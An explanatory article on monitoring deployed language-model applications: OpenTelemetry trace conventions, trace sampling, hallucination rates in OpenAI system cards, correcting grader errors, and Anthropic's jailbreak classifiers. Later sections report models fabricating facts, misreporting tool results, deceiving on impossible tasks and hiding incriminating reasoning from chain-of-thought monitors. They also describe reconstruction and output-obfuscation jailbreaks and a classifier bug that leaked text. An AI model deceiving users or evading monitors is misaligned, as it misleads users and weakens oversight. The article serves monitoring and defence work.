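# Monitoring deployed language-model applications with traces, evaluation datasets and experiment records

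## Recording a request: the OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI

Applications built on large language models can give a wrong or forbidden answer without any error message, so the teams that run them keep records to find such failures. An evaluation dataset is a versioned set of test cases, often with expected answers. An experiment run is one scored pass of a fixed version of the application over such a dataset, stored with its settings. A trace is the full record of what the application did for one request.

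OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that supplies code, a transport protocol and a shared vocabulary, called "semantic conventions", for recording what programs do as they run. An application that uses it produces a trace for each request, made up of spans, one per step. Each span has a start time, an end time and a set of named values called attributes. The semantic conventions let unconnected developers instrument different libraries in different languages and still record an HTTP request in a recognizable form (OpenTelemetry, 2026).

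The older conventions had names for web requests and database calls, but none for the model an application calls or the tokens it uses (the word fragments by which providers measure and bill text). OpenTelemetry formed a working group on generative AI in April 2024, according to the database company Greptime (2026). The group started with calls to language models and has since added agents, tool calls, text capture and quality scores.

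By 2024 several monitoring tools had invented their own field names. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Zach Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, warned that mismatched names put zeros in dashboards without raising an error. If a library records its token count under `llm.usage.total_tokens` but the dashboard adds up a field that begins with `gen_ai.usage`, the chart shows zero and an alarm for rising token use never goes off, even though every program is working correctly.

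The conventions are still unfinished. According to Groves, the first version worth relying on was 1.37, which introduced a structured message format in mid-2025. Versions 1.38 to 1.41 filled gaps. OpenTelemetry (2026) created a separate repository for the generative AI conventions on May 5, 2026, and moved all of them there in June with version 1.42.0 of the main conventions (Datadog, 2026). The new repository had no official release by August 21, according to Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026). The software developer Dan Holloran (2026) noted in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* that everything in it still had "Development" status on December 4.

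Attribute names can change under that status, and at least one apparently has. In the April 2026 text of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the attribute for tokens that a provider writes to its cache is `gen_ai.usage.cache_creation.input_tokens`. Holloran's December code uses `cache_write` in place of `cache_creation`. A chart that queries the April name would drop to zero after an upgrade, again with no error.

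Old and new names are also in use at the same time, because OpenTelemetry asks the makers of instrumentation (the code that produces spans) to keep emitting names from before version 1.37 until an operator opts in to the newer ones. In May 2026, Groves examined thirteen libraries and frameworks and found many other mismatches. Spring AI sent token counts as text rather than numbers. OpenLIT recorded tool calls as attributes of the parent span instead of as separate spans. Langfuse and OpenInference converted standard names into private ones. Groves called the ranking personal, and Datadog competes with some of the low-ranked tools. It is still easy to follow the advice to inspect the raw spans and run Weaver, OpenTelemetry's program for checking attributes against the official list. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026)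 describes a trial in which AI agents write the instrumentation, Weaver checks what it emits, and engineers review the result.

### A refund question as a trace

Take an invented web shop with a support assistant. A customer asks whether headphones that arrived 41 days ago can still go back for a refund. The shop's limit is 30 days. The assistant's code first searches the shop's policy documents and passes the best passages to a model along with the question. The model asks for the order record, the code looks it up, and the model writes an answer. That makes five spans:

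```
invoke_agent shop-assistant       3.9 s
├── retrieval refund-policies     0.2 s
├── chat gpt-4o                   1.1 s
├── execute_tool get_order        0.4 s
└── chat gpt-4o                   2.1 s
```

Each span name gives the operation first and then the agent, data source, model or tool. The top span follows OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. Durations come from the start and end times, so they need no attribute. The four inner steps take 3.8 seconds together and the application's own code accounts for the remaining tenth. With the default settings, the main attributes would look like this:

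| Span | Main attributes and values |
|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | `gen_ai.agent.name`: shop-assistant; `gen_ai.agent.version`: 2.3.0; `gen_ai.conversation.id`: conv_7041 |
| `retrieval` | `gen_ai.data_source.id`: refund-policies; `gen_ai.request.top_k`: 3 |
| first `chat` | `gen_ai.provider.name`: openai; `gen_ai.request.model`: gpt-4o; `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`: 1,840, of which 1,200 from cache; `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens`: 38; `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons`: tool_calls |
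| `execute_tool` | `gen_ai.tool.name`: get_order; `gen_ai.tool.type`: function; `gen_ai.tool.call.id`: call_19 |
| second `chat` | same provider and model; `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`: 1,970, of which 1,200 from cache; `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens`: 74; `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons`: stop |

The finish reason `tool_calls` means the model stopped to request a tool, and `stop` means it had finished. A value of `length` on the second call would mean the answer was cut off at the token limit. Both model calls would also carry `gen_ai.response.model`, the name of the model that answered. In OpenTelemetry's example, the request names `gpt-4` and the response comes from `gpt-4-0613`. Recording both names helps detect drift (a change over time in the model, its inputs or the software around it), but only when the provider returns a new name for a changed model.

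This metadata is useful for explaining cost and delay. Bertram (2026), in *Monitor Every GenAI Token with Grafana and Azure Monitor*, imagines a support agent that handles 40,000 conversations a month. The agent's bill doubles, but the ordinary dashboard shows only successful requests that take about a second each. With spans like those above, the team can add up tokens by model and see which tools ran in the expensive conversations.

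Providers can use the same field name for different counts. Holloran points out that OpenAI's input count includes cached tokens, while Anthropic's excludes them. If the shop sent the first call to Anthropic instead, and the text split into the same number of tokens, the provider's input field would hold 640 rather than 1,840. Copying that figure into the trace would make the call look about a third of its true size. The convention is to record the full total, so the instrumentation has to add the cached tokens to Anthropic's figure. A model-call span should also cover automatic retries. If the retry code sits outside the span, a refused request followed by a successful one looks like a single fast call.

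Now suppose the assistant wrongly replies that the shop accepts returns for 60 days and that the customer has plenty of time left. The default trace has the same five spans and the same finish reasons. The token counts are also similar, because the false reply is about as long as the true one.

| Attribute | On by default? | What it would show about the 60-day answer |
|---|---|---|
| Finish reason, tokens, duration | Yes | Nothing: a correct answer gives similar values |
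| `error.type` | Yes, if a step fails | Nothing: every step succeeded |
| `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | No | Which policy documents the search found |
| `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | No | The delivery date from the order system |
| `gen_ai.input.messages` | No | The policy passages and order data as the model received them |
| `gen_ai.output.messages` | No | The sentence about 60 days |

Some other wrong answers leave signs in the metadata. If the assistant stated a delivery date and the trace has no `execute_tool` span, the date did not come from the order system on that request. If the order lookup failed, `error.type` records the kind of error. Either is a reason for suspicion, but a reviewer would still need the text to know whether the customer was misled.

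The output alone isn't enough either, because "60 days" looks fine to a reviewer who doesn't know the policy. A reviewer needs both the input and the output to tell whether the model misread a correct policy or the search returned an expired one. If the search returned an expired policy, the answer is false even though it matches the retrieved document, and the fix belongs in the document store rather than in the prompt. The list of retrieved documents may not show which error occurred, because OpenTelemetry requires only an identifier and a relevance score for each document. If the shop has since edited the page, the identifier leads to the new text.

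### Prompts and answers stay out unless someone turns them on

OpenTelemetry tells instrumentation makers not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because of storage cost, regulation, and the need to control access to users' words separately from access to operational data. A default trace therefore cannot show a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement presented as fact, as in the refund case. Nor can it show a jailbreak, an input or series of inputs that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid. If a customer spends six messages talking the assistant into approving a refund against the rules, the conversation identifier links the six requests and the metadata may look slightly unusual, but the trace omits what the customer wrote.

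OpenTelemetry describes two ways to keep the text. The first is to record it on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable where volumes are manageable and either privacy rules don't apply or the storage complies with them, for example in a system not yet in production. The second, which it recommends for production, is to store the text elsewhere under separate access controls and put a reference on the span. The April version of the conventions still lists a common format for those references as work to do, so each team has to devise its own.

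The setting that turns on content capture varies from tool to tool. Holloran gives the variable `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_CONTENT`, with the default `NO_CONTENT`. NVIDIA's guardrails library, which also leaves capture off by default, reads a variable whose name ends in `CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT`. In the coding assistant VS Code Copilot, it is an editor setting, according to OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*. A team that sets one of these and assumes it covers the others can end up with text for some steps and not for others, and will probably not notice until it investigates a complaint. Text can also be missing because long prompts can exceed the limits that storage systems place on attributes, and because some instrumentation lets operators truncate messages.

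Once the text is available, a grader can score it. A grader is a program, often itself a language model, that checks an output against a stated criterion. The conventions define an event, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, that attaches the grader's score and explanation to the record. Boyu Wang notes that OpenTelemetry only records the result and does not do the grading. A groundedness score measures how far the retrieved documents support an answer. On the refund answer, it would make the error searchable if the grader saw the policy passages and judged correctly.

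### Which traces to keep

Busy applications often store only a sample of their traces, and the moment of choosing matters a great deal when failures are rare.

Under head sampling, the tracing code decides whether to keep a trace when the request begins, usually at random, and the later spans follow that decision. This avoids collecting spans that would be discarded, but the decision can't take into account how the request turns out. For a model call, OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that a sampler should be able to see at the start: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port.

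Tail sampling waits until a trace is complete before deciding whether to keep it. The system can then keep every trace with an error, or every one that took longer than ten seconds. It must hold the spans of all current requests in memory and collect each trace's spans in one place, which takes a lot of resources when an agent runs for an hour. It also has to estimate when a trace has ended, and a late span may arrive after the decision.

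Some invented figures show what each method loses. Suppose the shop has 40,000 conversations a month, as in Bertram's example, and records one trace for each. In 400 of them, a step fails with an error. In another 20, every step succeeds but the assistant gives a wrong answer. The shop can afford to store about 800 traces.

- Head sampling at 2% keeps about 800 traces. On average they include 8 of the 400 errors and 0.4 of the 20 wrong answers. The chance of keeping no wrong answer at all is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.
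- Tail sampling that keeps every error and 1% of the rest stores about 796 traces, among them all 400 errors. On average it keeps 0.2 of the wrong answers, and the chance of keeping none is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

So for the same storage, the rule that keeps every visible failure keeps fewer of the silent ones. Tail sampling is more likely than random sampling to keep a wrong answer only if the trace already contains some sign of the error, such as a grader's score or a customer's complaint, when the sampling decision is made. Grading every answer before deciding what to store would fix this, but most requests would then need a second model call.

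The tail sample also overstates the error rate. Half of the stored traces contain an error, although the true rate is 1%. To recover the true rate, the team has to count each randomly chosen trace as 100 and each error as one. Head sampling at a fixed rate needs no such correction, so it is better for tracking a rate over time.

Under the OpenTelemetry conventions, instrumentation should run the code that uploads text to separate storage whether or not the sampler keeps the trace. A team that sets this up could have the text of all 40,000 conversations but the spans of only 800. When a customer complains, the team will have the text of the conversation, but the timings and the tree of steps may well be missing.

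### What studies of agent logs add

The refund assistant is a small agent with one tool. In *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026 on the records agents leave. For the studies about producing logs, they asked where in the system logging happens, what it records and how it gets the information.

Their scheme divides "where" into three levels: the whole run, the single call to a model or tool, and the exchange between agents or systems. The refund trace covers the first two. It would need the third if `get_order` passed the request to a second agent belonging to a warehouse company. Wang and colleagues found that studies cover local activity well and exchanges between agents much less consistently. They argue that the link between the two sides has to be preserved during the exchange, in addition to a record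 of what happened on each side. If the warehouse's agent starts a new trace, the shop has no sure way to join the two records.

On "what", most of the logging approaches record inputs, outputs, timings and context. Fewer record the agent's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted, because a program can observe a tool call directly, while developers have to build the agent to expose a plan or attach an authorization to an action. If the shop's assistant could issue refunds, an auditor would ask who had allowed a given refund, but OpenTelemetry's list of attributes for a tool span has no field for permission. Wang and colleagues conclude that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence, in the sense that a trace can contain every token count and timestamp and still lack the fact needed to answer a particular question.

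Most systems collect data through instrumentation inside the agent's own software, as OpenTelemetry does. A smaller group collects it from outside. AgentSight, for instance, places probes in the operating system's kernel and at the point where programs encrypt their network traffic. Such a system could detect a refund request to the payment service even if the assistant's developers forgot to write a span for it, but it would have trouble linking the request to a particular conversation. Wang and colleagues found only a few approaches that combine the two methods.

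AgentTrace, by AlSayyad and colleagues, keeps one of the fuller records of an agent's internal workings in the survey. It wraps the public methods of a Python agent and records their arguments and return values, along with model calls, contextual events and any reasoning the agent puts into words. Its advantage over the conventions is that it records the ordinary code between model calls. If the shop's assistant had a method that computes the days since delivery, a bug might make it return 14 instead of 41. The order tool would have returned the right date, and the model would have reasoned correctly from the wrong number. The refund trace has no span for that method. With text capture on, the 14 would appear in the model's input with no sign of where it came from, whereas AgentTrace would have the method's arguments and its faulty result. (A later section covers tracing a failure back to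 its step.) Recorded reasoning deserves more caution, because it is text the agent produced and may not be what actually caused its actions.

A wider record is also harder to compare across runs. Wang and colleagues describe the questions, retrieved passages and messages in agent logs as largely unstructured. A team can count finish reasons over 40,000 conversations with one query, but it cannot count how often the assistant misjudged a return window if that judgment is recorded in free prose that each run words differently. Agent Execution Records, a format by Vispute and colleagues, partly addresses this by giving each step separate fields for intent, observation, inference, evidence and changes of plan. An analyst then knows where to look, though the fields may still contain prose.

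Comparing agents from different frameworks also requires converting their logs to a common format. Most of the conversion systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed use fixed rules, so each new log format needs a new adapter. A prototype called FOAP uses a language model to convert events while the agent runs, and it also keeps the raw events. It handles changing formats better than fixed rules do, but its success rate can fall as the events become more varied, and heavier traffic slows it down. Even in a common format, the same field can have different meanings, as with the two providers' counts of "input tokens".

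## Hallucination: counting factual errors in ChatGPT traffic

OpenAI publishes a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. Since August 2025, several cards have estimated how often the model makes false statements when answering the kinds of questions people ask ChatGPT. As the refund case showed, token counts and finish reasons can't provide that estimate. It requires checking the answers against the facts, and OpenAI uses another model for most of that checking.

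### The GPT-5 measurement

For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and collected answers from two new models and the two they replaced, with web browsing switched on. A grader, itself a language model with web access, extracted factual claims from the answers and looked for major and minor errors. The text of the card gives only relative improvements. The accompanying chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, has the rates themselves:

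| Model | Claims with any error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 (its predecessor) | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o (its predecessor) | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The first error column includes minor errors and the second doesn't. gpt-5-thinking made about 7.5 claims per answer, and 4.5% of them were wrong. If errors were independent, about 29% of its answers would contain at least one error, major or minor, which is six times the 4.8% in the table. Errors probably cluster in hard questions, which would lower the 29%, but the chance that an answer contains a mistake is still likely to be higher than 4.8%.

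The last column matters because a model can make fewer errors by saying less. gpt-5-main made 13% fewer correct claims per answer than GPT-4o, but its wrong claims fell proportionally more, from about 1.0 to 0.6 per answer, so brevity explains only part of the improvement.

To check the grader, OpenAI had people judge the extracted claims independently, and their judgments matched the grader's 75% of the time. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. The people saw only claims the grader had extracted, so this check could not reveal errors in sentences the grader had skipped.

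The 75% agreement rate is hard to interpret without knowing which claims the people saw. If only 4.5% of claims are wrong, a useless grader that passes every claim is right 95.5% of the time. A grader that flags at most 13% of claims can disagree with people on 25% of them only if the people flag many claims that the grader passes, which doesn't fit OpenAI's account of the disagreements. Most likely, the people saw an unusually large share of doubtful claims, but OpenAI doesn't report that share. It also doesn't report how many errors the grader catches or how many correct claims it wrongly flags. Correcting the published rates would require both figures.

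OpenAI describes the grading steps more fully for two public sets of prompts, LongFact, which asks for long factual answers, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. First, o3 lists every factual claim relevant to the prompt. OpenAI then splits the claims into groups of ten and gives each group, with the prompt and the full answer, to another copy of o3, which searches the web and marks each claim true, false or unsure. The models tested this way included o3 itself. On these prompts, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, compared with about a third as many on the ChatGPT prompts.

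On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking gave a wrong answer 40% of the time without web access. The same model can therefore have a "hallucination rate" of 4.5% or 40%, depending on the questions, the tools and what counts as one error.

### Later cards use harder prompts

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeated the measurement for GPT-5.2, again on representative prompts. The thinking version did about as well as its predecessors or slightly better. OpenAI also used a classifier to select prompts on five topics, including tax, law and current events, and found a hallucination rate below 1% on each with browsing on. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking, at maximum reasoning effort and with a search tool. The two descriptions can both be right, since a 30%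 reduction from an error rate of 5%, for example, would leave 3.5%.

In 2026, OpenAI switched to prompts on which users had flagged factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has no hallucination section, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* quotes results on such prompts from the model's announcement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, *GPT-5.6 System Card* and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (all 2026) also use flagged conversations, after OpenAI has removed identifying details.

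OpenAI's August update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), has the fullest description. It covers three sets of prompts: ChatGPT conversations heavy in factual content, conversations that users flagged, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI chose them to show where the model is most likely to hallucinate, and warns that the rates do not reflect how common errors are in production.

| Date | Model | Prompts | Result |
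|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | User-flagged | Claims 33% less likely to be false; answers 18% less likely to contain an error |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | User-flagged | Claims 23% "more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's; answers contain an error 3% less often |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | User-flagged | Slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5; repeats the flagged error significantly less often |
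| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, new ChatGPT version | All three sets | Error rates roughly 60% below GPT-5.5 Instant's |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | User-flagged | Substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol; significantly less likely to repeat the flagged error |

These percentages cannot be chained together because the baseline changes from row to row. The two 2025 cards also count only answers with a *major* error, while the 2026 cards count answers with any error. GPT-5.6 Sol's July result is only slightly better than its predecessor's. The 60% improvement reported in August is for a newer version of Sol, compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced in ChatGPT.

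The April row shows why errors need to be counted both per claim and per answer. OpenAI explains the gap between 23% and 3% by noting that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per answer, and invented figures show that this can explain the gap. Suppose the old model makes 8 claims per answer and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. About 57% of answers then contain an error. If the new model cuts the chance by 23%, to 7.7%, but makes 10 claims, about 55% of answers contain one. That is a relative fall of 3%, so a user who relies on the whole answer benefits little from the more reliable claims. This example treats the 23% as a fall in the error rate. Read literally, OpenAI's wording would mean that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, which is possible on such a hard set.

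User-flagged conversations are useful for finding out whether a known mistake comes back, which is what the second metric in the GPT-5.6 and Astra cards measures. They are a poor basis for an overall error rate, both because they are hard and because they were selected for containing errors. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of error on each of 200 questions, and users flag the roughly 100 it gets wrong. If the same model answers those 100 again, it will make only about 50 errors, even though it hasn't improved. A fair comparison therefore has to rerun the old model on the same questions. Even then, the questions come disproportionately from the weak spots of the models that produced the flagged answers.

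Users can also flag only the errors they notice. If the shop's assistant wrongly tells a customer that they have 60 days to return an item, the customer has no reason to complain until the shop refuses the refund, and may have closed the chat by then. Flagged conversations will therefore contain many errors about things users already know, but fewer that users believed.

### Checking an answer against its own documents

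OpenAI's grader checks answers against the open web. This is little help to the shop, where the right answer depends on the company's policy and the customer's order. But if the shop has turned on text capture, the trace contains the evidence the model was given, and a grader can compare the answer with that evidence.

The procedure resembles the one OpenAI used for LongFact. A model rewrites the answer as separate claims that each make sense alone. The grader then compares each claim with the retrieved passages and tool results and marks it as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. The groundedness score is the share of claims that the evidence supports.

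Suppose the assistant's full reply was that the headphones arrived 41 days ago, that the shop accepts returns for 60 days, that the customer has plenty of time left, and that return postage is free. Suppose also that the shop really does pay the postage, though no policy page mentions it. The verdicts depend on which page the search found:

| Claim | True? | Verdict with the current 30-day policy | Verdict with an expired 60-day policy |
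|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived 41 days ago | Yes | Supported by the order record | Supported by the order record |
| Returns accepted for 60 days | No | Contradicted | Supported |
| Plenty of time left | No | Contradicted | Supported |
| Return postage is free | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Groundedness is 25% with the current policy and 75% with the expired one. With the current policy, the contradicted claims show that the model misread a correct document. The grader makes no mistake in either column, but with the expired policy it passes both false claims and flags a true one.

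Wang and colleagues argue that conclusions from agent logs need a suitable reference criterion as well as evidence. Here the retrieved page is the wrong reference for judging whether an answer is true. The shop could store a version number and expiry date with each policy page and copy both into the retrieval span. A simple rule could then flag every answer that relied on an expired page, without a grader. The rule would miss policy changes that nobody recorded, so it would still be worth comparing the document store with the policy in force every month.

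Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors. If the assistant writes that the shop refunds unopened headphones within 30 days, and the splitting model shortens this to "the shop refunds headphones within 30 days", the grader may reject a correct answer. Averaging can also hide an important error, since an answer with nine harmless supported claims and a false deadline scores 90%. For a refund assistant, it makes more sense to flag any answer in which the evidence contradicts a claim about money or dates.

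The check needs about two model calls per answer, one to split the answer into claims and one to judge up to ten of them. Checking all 40,000 of the shop's monthly conversations would take about 80,000 calls, even if each had only one answer. A random sample of 2,000 conversations would take about 4,000 calls and would be enough to track the overall error rate, though not to find every bad answer.

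### Clues in the reasoning and the tool calls

Monitors can find some made-up statements without looking up any facts. Before releasing GPT-5.2, OpenAI ran monitors over large samples of live traffic from early trials of the model. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before answering, and looked for answers that misrepresented that reasoning or the model's actions. Examples include a fabricated fact or citation, a false account of what a tool had returned, or more confidence than the reasoning justified. OpenAI calls all of this deception and found a rate of 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking.

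Several artificial tests in the same card showed the opposite trend. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about them and demanded a strict output format, such as a single integer, GPT-5.2 Thinking answered anyway 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. On coding tasks designed to be impossible, the deception rate rose from 17.6% to 25.6%. Live traffic is the better guide to what ChatGPT users encountered, but the missing-image test is more relevant to a company whose software sends the model scanned charts and accepts only integers in reply.

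Monitoring the reasoning would not catch the refund error if the search had found an expired policy, because the reasoning would follow from that policy without any sign of deception. The method also depends on the chain of thought revealing the problem, and OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information there.

A failed tool call is a simpler clue, and ordinary traces record it. OpenAI tested models on browsing tasks in which it had disabled the tools or made them return errors. It classified 61% of o3's responses as deceptive and 11% of gpt-5-thinking's. A team can check its own traffic by selecting every trace with a failed search or tool span and asking a grader whether the answer admits the failure. In the shop's invented month, 400 conversations contain a failed step, so this takes 400 short grader calls instead of 80,000.

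### Correcting a rate for the grader's mistakes

Graders miss some wrong answers and flag some correct ones. A grader's sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct answers that it passes. The flagged share of all answers is therefore:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

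true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and it flags 12% of answers. The true rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.07 / 0.75, which is about 9.3%. The same grader becomes much less useful as an alarm when errors are rarer, because its precision, the share of flagged answers that are really wrong, falls:

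| True rate | Wrong answers flagged, per 1,000 answers | Correct answers flagged, per 1,000 answers | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.3% | 75 | 45 | 62% |
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 0.05% | 0.4 | 50 | 0.8% |

At a true rate of 2%, the grader flags 6.5% of answers, and three out of four flags are false alarms. The last row shows the shop's invented month, with 20 silent wrong answers in 40,000 conversations. The grader would flag about 2,015 conversations, of which 16 are real errors. These flags are too imprecise to act on, but they can still be a good way to choose which traces to store. If the shop filled its 800 stored traces at random from the flagged conversations, it would keep about 6 of the 20 wrong answers on average, compared with 0.4 under plain random sampling.

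The formula also limits how often the grader behind OpenAI's published figures could have flagged correct claims. If fewer than 1% of claims on legal or tax prompts were flagged for GPT-5.2, the grader's specificity on those prompts must have been about 99% or better. But its sensitivity could still have been low. A grader that missed half of all errors could flag just under 1% of claims when nearly 2% were wrong.

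False alarms also make two models look more alike than they are. Suppose, for illustration, that the grader in the GPT-5 card had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97% on claims from both thinking models. The corrected rates would then be about 1.9% for gpt-5-thinking and 12.6% for o3, a reduction of 85% rather than the 65% OpenAI reported. If the grader's accuracy differs between the two models, the correction could instead make the reduction smaller.

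The corrected rate is sensitive to small errors in the specificity estimate. With 12% of answers flagged and a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 93% gives a corrected rate of 6.8%, and 97% gives 11.7%. If the grader flags only 4% of answers and the team believes its specificity is 95%, the formula gives a negative rate. In that case, either the sample is too small or the specificity on live traffic is higher than the team thought.

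Reviewers estimate the grader's specificity and sensitivity by comparing its verdicts with their own labels, and they have to label many answers when errors are rare. A specificity of 95% measured on 200 correct answers has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and a sensitivity of 80% measured on 100 wrong answers has a margin of about 8 points. If 2% of answers are wrong, reviewers would have to read about 5,000 random answers to find those 100. They could find them faster among answers the grader has flagged, but a set drawn only from there would omit every error the grader missed and make its sensitivity look perfect. Reviewers therefore also need to read some unflagged answers and give them more weight in the calculation, as with the sampled traces earlier.

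### When the grader changes

A team may switch to a newer grader model because it is cheaper or better, or because the provider has withdrawn the old one. Suppose the shop's true error rate stays at 2% and the new grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. The flagged rate then falls from 6.5% to about 3.8%. On a dashboard this looks like a large improvement in the assistant, although the assistant hasn't changed. If the team uses each grader's own sensitivity and specificity, the formula gives 2% both before and after the switch.

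OpenAI's own records contain a shift of this kind, though in a test of health answers. HealthBench scores a model's replies to health questions against written criteria. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a score of 63.3% in March 2026 and, after updating its implementation of the test, 60.7% in April, before any adjustment for length. The average reply length was almost the same both times. OpenAI had recomputed the older models' scores, so readers of the April card could compare them fairly with GPT-5.5. Comparing GPT-5.5's unadjusted 58.4% with the March figure instead would have shown a drop of almost five points, about half of it due to the change in GPT-5.2's score. OpenAI notes that comparison scores may come from later versions of the older models.

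The data can also affect a grader's results. When OpenAI replayed past conversations with a new model, it saw an apparent rise in fabricated facts and suspected that removing identifying details from the data was causing false positives. For instance, if the software that removes these details replaces a real company's name with an invented one, a grader that looks up the company will find nothing. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI again cautioned that its grader for fabricated facts was known to have lower precision.

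People's standards also change. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) found that people need criteria to grade outputs but revise those criteria as they read the outputs, which the paper calls criteria drift. A reviewer at the shop might at first accept "you have plenty of time left" whenever the deadline hasn't passed, but may start marking it as an error after reading an answer that told a customer this on the last day. Labels from before and after that decision then apply different standards, and a grader that agreed with the old labels will seem to have got worse.

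Teams usually handle a change of grader by keeping a fixed set of human-labeled answers and running each new grader on it before the switch. Each entry should hold the answer, the evidence from the trace, the label, and the version of the criteria behind the label. The team can then calculate the new grader's sensitivity and specificity. Ideally, it also runs both graders on live traffic for a week or two so that the old and new series overlap. Each experiment run should record the grader's model, prompt and settings along with those of the application.

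Rerunning a grader on 500 stored answers takes only about 500 model calls, but having people label those answers is expensive. At five minutes per answer, 500 labels take about 42 hours, or 84 if two reviewers label each answer so that the team can see where they disagree. If the criteria change, reviewers have to recheck at least the borderline cases. The set also becomes outdated as the shop adds products and policies and as new models phrase their answers differently, so reviewers have to keep adding recent answers while retaining enough old ones to compare graders over time.

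## Jailbreaks: Anthropic's classifiers and misuse investigations

A factual check would pass a jailbroken answer that is accurate. To catch it, a monitor has to compare the exchange with rules about what the model may help with. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two papers on classifiers that do this and several reports on accounts it banned for misuse.

The papers focus on universal jailbreaks, single methods that get a model to answer most forbidden questions in a field. Someone without training who wants to make a chemical weapon needs reliable answers to many questions in a row, so one leaked answer is much less useful than a method that keeps working.

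### Training a classifier before the attacks arrive

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trained classifiers starting from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The list permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A model without the usual training to refuse wrote questions and answers for each category. The team then translated and paraphrased these examples, combined them with known jailbreak techniques, and had a model devise further attacks. The pool of harmless examples came from outside contractors, not from users' conversations. This method let Anthropic train the classifiers without waiting for real attacks, and cover a new danger by changing the list and generating new data.

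The system had two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. The output classifier estimated after each token whether the full answer would be harmful, so it could stop an answer before it was finished.

Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype guarded by its classifiers, offering rewards of up to $15,000. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get it to answer ten forbidden questions. No reported attack got all ten answered with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

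The widely quoted low refusal rate comes from an improved version of the classifiers, which used a different constitution covering chemical weapons. This version blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts of kinds not in its training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Participants in the two-month program never attacked this version. The Decoder (2025) reported that Anthropic opened a public demo to attackers from February 3 to 10, 2025. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug-bounty program for the first generation found one universal jailbreak.

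One apparently successful jailbreak in the two-month program came from a software bug. After the classifier flagged an answer, the system could still send the user up to 128 more tokens. A log of only the classifier's decisions would have shown the answer as blocked, so a trace should also record the text that reached the user.

### Why the classifier reads both sides

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed in the separate classifiers. In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, which the model reassembles. In an output obfuscation attack, the model gives its answer in disguised terms, which sometimes make sense only to a reader who has seen the request.

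Ordinary conversation has the same property. If the shop's assistant replies "Yes, the second one is fine", a classifier that sees only the reply can't tell whether the assistant has recommended a pair of headphones or approved a forbidden refund, and one that sees only the customer's message can't tell whether the assistant agreed. Making both classifiers more accurate wouldn't fix this, because some of the information is available only when the message and reply are read together.

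Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained an "exchange classifier". It checks the request first, then checks the answer in batches, together with the request, as the model writes it. This also helps against reconstruction attacks, because the pieces often become recognizable once the model starts to put them together.

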